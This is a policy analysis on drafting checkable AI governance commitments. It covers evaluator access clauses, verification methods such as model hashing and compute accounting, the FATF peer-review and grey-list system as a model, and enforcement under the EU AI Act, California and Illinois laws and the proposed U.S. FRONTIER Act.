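The Seoul deadline for safety frameworks probably worked because anyone could check whether a company had published a document by the Paris summit. The duties inside the frameworks had no such test, and companies worded them with phrases like "may consider". Drafters who want companies to do more than publish a document have to give each duty a test that is just as easy to check.

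### From "sufficient access" to a duty

The Call for Control, in the text that the President of Finland published, calls for "qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks". "Sufficient access" could mean either a customer account or access to the model's weights.

The table fills the gaps one at a time.

| Gap | Addition | Reason for this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Each participating government, which must bind the developers in its territory | Governments sign the text, so other signatories can hold them to it |
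| Model class | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers can plan for it before training starts |
| Access level | The version with the fewest safeguards, its full reasoning text and the developer's own test records | Enough to check most claims about dangerous abilities without handing over the weights |
| Deadline | 30 days before release, or before more than 100 employees can use the model | A headcount covers internal use without an argument over what is "high-risk" |
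| Proof | A public list by 31 March each year | Outsiders can check it without asking anyone |
| Exception | At least 10 days if waiting would leave a known security flaw open | The exception has a limit, and the list shows who used it |

Together these additions give the following clause:

> Each participating government will require developers based in its territory to let two evaluators examine every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Both evaluators must be on the list kept by the international network of testing institutes, and the government's own testing institute will choose one of them. The evaluators will receive the version with the fewest safeguards, its full reasoning text and the records of the developer's own risk tests. Their access will begin at least 30 days before release or before more than 100 employees can use the model, whichever comes first. A government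 may shorten this period to 10 days if waiting would leave a known security flaw open. By 31 March each year, each government will publish a list of the models covered in the previous year, giving the evaluators, the dates of access, any refused requests and the reason for any shortened period.

The network would have to agree to keep such a list. Negotiators can change every number in the clause without damaging it, as long as a number remains.

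#### An illustration with three invented countries

Suppose analysts score three countries for 2028 on the G20 Research Group's scale from −1 to +1. The countries and all the facts about them are invented.

Aldora's developers released four covered models. The minister launched an "access initiative" with guidelines and a conference, and evaluators got customer accounts on the day of each release. Brenland's developer released three covered models. The regulator quietly added a licence condition, and evaluators got full access to all three on time, including 12 days with one model under the exception. Brenland's list came out on 20 March. Castria passed a law, and evaluators got full access to four of its five models on time, but they got access to the fifth only three days before release. Castria's list came out in June.

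Under the vague wording, each analyst has to decide what to measure, so one looks at the government's effort and another at what the evaluators received. A country scored under the precise wording gets +1 if every model and the list met the terms, 0 if at least half of the models did, and −1 otherwise.

| Country | Vague version, judged by effort | Vague version, judged by access | Precise version |
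|---|---|---|---|
| Aldora | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Brenland | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Castria | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average as a percentage | 83% | 67% | 50% |

Brenland moves from last in the first analyst's ranking to first under the precise version, and Aldora falls from joint first to last. The average also falls, which helps explain why governments like vague wording. Sponsors of a precise text can expect worse headlines in the first year, even if evaluators are getting more access than before.

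A developer could stay just under the clause's precise thresholds by stopping training at 9 × 10^25 operations or limiting a model to 99 employees. Evaluators with full access could also do poor work. People can use the clause to judge whether a government kept its promise about access, but not whether the models are safe.

### Five ways of checking

The easiest check is a common form that each developer or government fills in about itself. Companies answered the Hiroshima questionnaire in their own words, so a better form would ask for dates, counts and yes-or-no answers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law, would require developers to make their reports on new models machine-readable so that software could compare them. Such a form makes omissions easy to spot, but it does little to reveal false answers.

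In a peer review, officials from several countries examine another country's laws and practice and publish what they find. Peer review suits duties that fall on governments. Reviewers can be lenient because they know their own country will be reviewed too.

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes two kinds of independent audit. "Large" developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework. "Very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate. A company that promises little can easily pass the first kind of audit. The second kind is more valuable but needs a standard. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers could disagree completely about whether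 a model meets it.

At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports that Utah legislators are looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still hire the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the findings. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensing verifiers to putting detailed technical standards into law, because capabilities and good practice keep changing. With licensing, however, nobody can tell from the law alone what a developer must do to pass.

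A right of inspection lets an institution enter and look for itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a "challenge inspection" of another at short notice. No member has done so, probably because the demand would amount to a public accusation. A text on AI would do better to provide for routine visits, which imply no accusation. The institution in the Call for Control would "enable verification", which may not mean that it would have inspectors.

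#### Checking without revealing secrets

Evaluators can use technical methods to answer a few narrow questions without the developer exposing the model. Suppose an evaluator tests a model in May and the developer releases it in June. In May, the developer can give the evaluator a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if even one of the model's parameters changes. If the hash is the same in June, the evaluator can tell that the file is the same without seeing the parameters. Someone still has to confirm that the company's servers run that file.

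A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip, could run an evaluator's secret questions on a developer's secret model and release only the score. Both sides would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, would reduce the need for that trust. But producing one takes far more computing power than running the test.

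Governments could also check whether a developer has declared all its large training runs. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 32,000 chips working for 90 days. That many chips are hard to hide, though newer chips reduce the number needed and a developer could spread them over several sites.

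Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute considers superintelligence a likely cause of human extinction. They propose to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and to require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, because tamper-resistant on-chip monitoring still needs development. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. A text on disclosure needs much less than this. Counting chips shows only how much computing a developer used, so it can't replace an evaluator.

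### What the Financial Action Task Force shows

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which Brookings recommends as a model for AI, is the best example of peer review that has consequences without a treaty. The procedure that leads to its blacklist is at least as useful to drafters as the blacklist itself.

Assessors from other countries study a country's laws, visit its officials and banks, and write a report that FATF's members discuss and adopt. The report grades the country on 40 recommendations, to show whether it has the right laws and institutions, and on 11 outcomes, to show whether they work. A country with serious weaknesses normally gets about a year to improve. If it doesn't improve, FATF may put it on a public "grey list" with an agreed plan. In the worst cases, FATF may put it on the blacklist and call on its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures.

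The Financial Action Task Force put South Africa on its grey list in February 2023 with 22 actions to complete, and removed it in October 2025. The South African authorities knew what they had to do and who would judge whether they had done it. No AI declaration has yet specified both for a government.

The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing made countries more likely to criminalise terrorist financing in line with the standards, partly because banks and investors treated listed countries as riskier. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found in 2016 that the number of cross-border payments listed countries received fell by up to 10%, while the number they sent did not change. The size of the effect is uncertain because listed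 countries often have other problems that deter investors, and statistical methods cannot fully correct for them.

There is less evidence that the system reduces crime. In its own 2022 review, FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had poor results. Governments can pass a law to get off a list without catching many more money launderers.

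The lists also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Banks closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because the extra checks cost more than the business was worth. Some governments used FATF's recommendation on nonprofits as an excuse to restrict their critics. FATF began a study of these unintended consequences in 2021 and revised that recommendation in 2023. A list for AI could have similar effects if cloud companies refused every customer from a listed country, including its universities.

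The analogy with AI is weakest on enforcement. FATF's lists work because thousands of banks control a country's access to international finance, and their regulators make them heed the lists. The nearest equivalents for AI are the cloud companies, but the largest, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, also develop or finance frontier models.

Powerful countries have also stayed off the lists. In 2016 the United States received the lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership but never went on the grey list. Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a system that is strict only with weaker countries would miss most of them. FATF also had decades to develop its methods, issuing its first recommendations in 1990 and grading results systematically only after 2013, whereas tests for AI models can be out of date within a year.

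An AI text could still copy the two sets of grades, one for whether a country requires access for evaluators and the other for whether evaluators actually got it. It could also copy the one-year warning. Publishing the names of governments that missed the 31 March deadline would be a mild penalty, but it would not depend on banks.

### How national law can carry a principle

An international principle becomes enforceable when a national regulator can demand evidence and punish a refusal. The EU has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn.

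The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission can also penalise a developer for refusing information or access, so hiding evidence doesn't protect it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how firmly it will use them.

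California's SB 53, already in force, offers another way to enforce international standards. It requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they incorporate these standards, and to follow what they publish. If the OECD and the testing institutes agreed on a format for test results, a developer that adopted it in its framework could face a penalty for not using it. But a developer could also say that it incorporates the standard only in part, so this approach works best for a standard that customers already expect developers to follow.

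Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that goes a step further than California's by requiring an independent audit from 2028. The sponsors Bores and colleagues count it among the three strongest in the country.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would reward developers for being certified. The state would approve private bodies to certify developers, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. That is a strong incentive, but it could leave victims without compensation if a certifier was careless. AB 1405, a separate bill from that year, proposed a public register of AI auditors through which people could also report misconduct. Both bills have been amended, so a drafter should check the latest version and legal status of each before borrowing from it.

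#### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the bill could become part of a larger one for a December vote.

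The bill's contents have since become less clear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting it and may continue without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. By 29 November she had released an outline but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next one, where Democrats will have majorities in both chambers. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel expected a comprehensive AI law within a year.

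Several clauses are worth copying whatever happens to the bill. A licensed verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the report first. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access. If an official thought the developer had removed too much from the public version, the Commerce Department would have 30 days to decide.

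The bill would also limit the government's emergency orders to stop a model. The June order against Anthropic's models gave no details of the danger. Under the bill, an emergency order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and a provisional order would expire after at most 45 days. These limits would apply only to orders about an imminent catastrophic risk, so they might not cover an export control imposed on other grounds.

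If a verifier finds a developer's planned repairs inadequate, the developer must send that opinion to the government, but the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to repair anything. The bill leaves the conditions for mandatory corrective action to later regulations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

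The timetable is slow as well. Suppose a new version with the same deadlines became law on 1 July 2027. The licensing rules would be due by 28 December. If the first verifier was licensed three months later, the largest developers would have until March 2029 to hire a verifier. The simpler compliance audits would be due by July 2028.

The July version would stop states from putting new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so it could displace Illinois's audit duty before it starts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline would instead let stricter state laws stand. International negotiators must also choose between a fixed common rule and a minimum that members may exceed. The minimum is safer, because a weak rule does less damage if members can go beyond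 it. Schruers objects that companies need one consistent set of rules. That objection is strongest where duties conflict, and weaker where one is stricter than another, because a company can then meet the strictest version everywhere.

### Incentives that need no treaty

A government can begin with its own purchases by requiring any supplier of a frontier model to provide an evaluator's report in the common format, often without a new law. American federal agencies already apply a similar requirement to cloud services through FedRAMP, a security authorisation programme. The method works poorly if only one company sells what the government needs, so smaller countries would do better to agree on a contract clause and apply it together.

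Controlling market entry is stronger because it also covers private customers, but few governments outside the EU can realistically impose an outright ban. A milder option is to admit models with a report immediately and delay those without one. The developer loses sales for as long as it refuses to provide a report, but the country still gets the model eventually.

Of the possible incentives, companies are most likely to welcome having one evaluation report recognised in several countries. The Medical Device Single Audit Program already lets regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States use one audit of a manufacturer's quality system, while each still decides which devices to allow. AI regulators could accept one evaluator's report on the same terms. Developers might choose the most lenient evaluator, so the regulators need a shared right to remove evaluators from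 the approved list.

Governments respond to conditions on access to shared tests. The network of testing institutes could give detailed results and help with methods only to members that publish their own results on time. Poorer countries should get a few extra years to comply and help with staffing, because otherwise the rule would exclude the countries that most need others' results.

### Signs that a text will fail

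A reviewer can find most weaknesses before anyone signs. The table gives examples from real texts.

| Sign | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined adjective | "Sufficient access" in the Call for Control | List what the evaluator receives |
| No actor | Evaluators "granted" access, without saying by whom | Name who must give it |
| No reporting date | Bores and colleagues' request that laboratories "immediately" agree on a pace for development | Give a day, and say what must exist by then |
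| No named recipient | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" in the Call for Control | Name the office that receives the report and those it must warn |
| No consequence | The Call for Control has none for a company that refuses | At least a public list of refusals |
| An exemption for the wrong people | The FRONTIER Act's "large" developers must have over $50 million in revenue as well as $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a laboratory that spends $3 billion and sells nothing is exempt | Let either test be enough |
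| A duty without a penalty | The FRONTIER Act's penalty clause for the largest developers omits their duty to keep assessment records for five years | Check every duty against the penalty clause |

The last example looks like a drafting mistake. The penalty clause cites the subsection just before the one on records, but that subsection lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and puts no duty on developers. Someone probably added or moved a subsection and didn't update the letters in the penalty clause.

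The sponsors can find many of the remaining gaps cheaply by giving the draft and a hypothetical case to two lawyers who took no part in the negotiations, and asking each separately whether the developer in the case complied. If the lawyers disagree, the sponsors should rewrite the clause before asking governments to sign.
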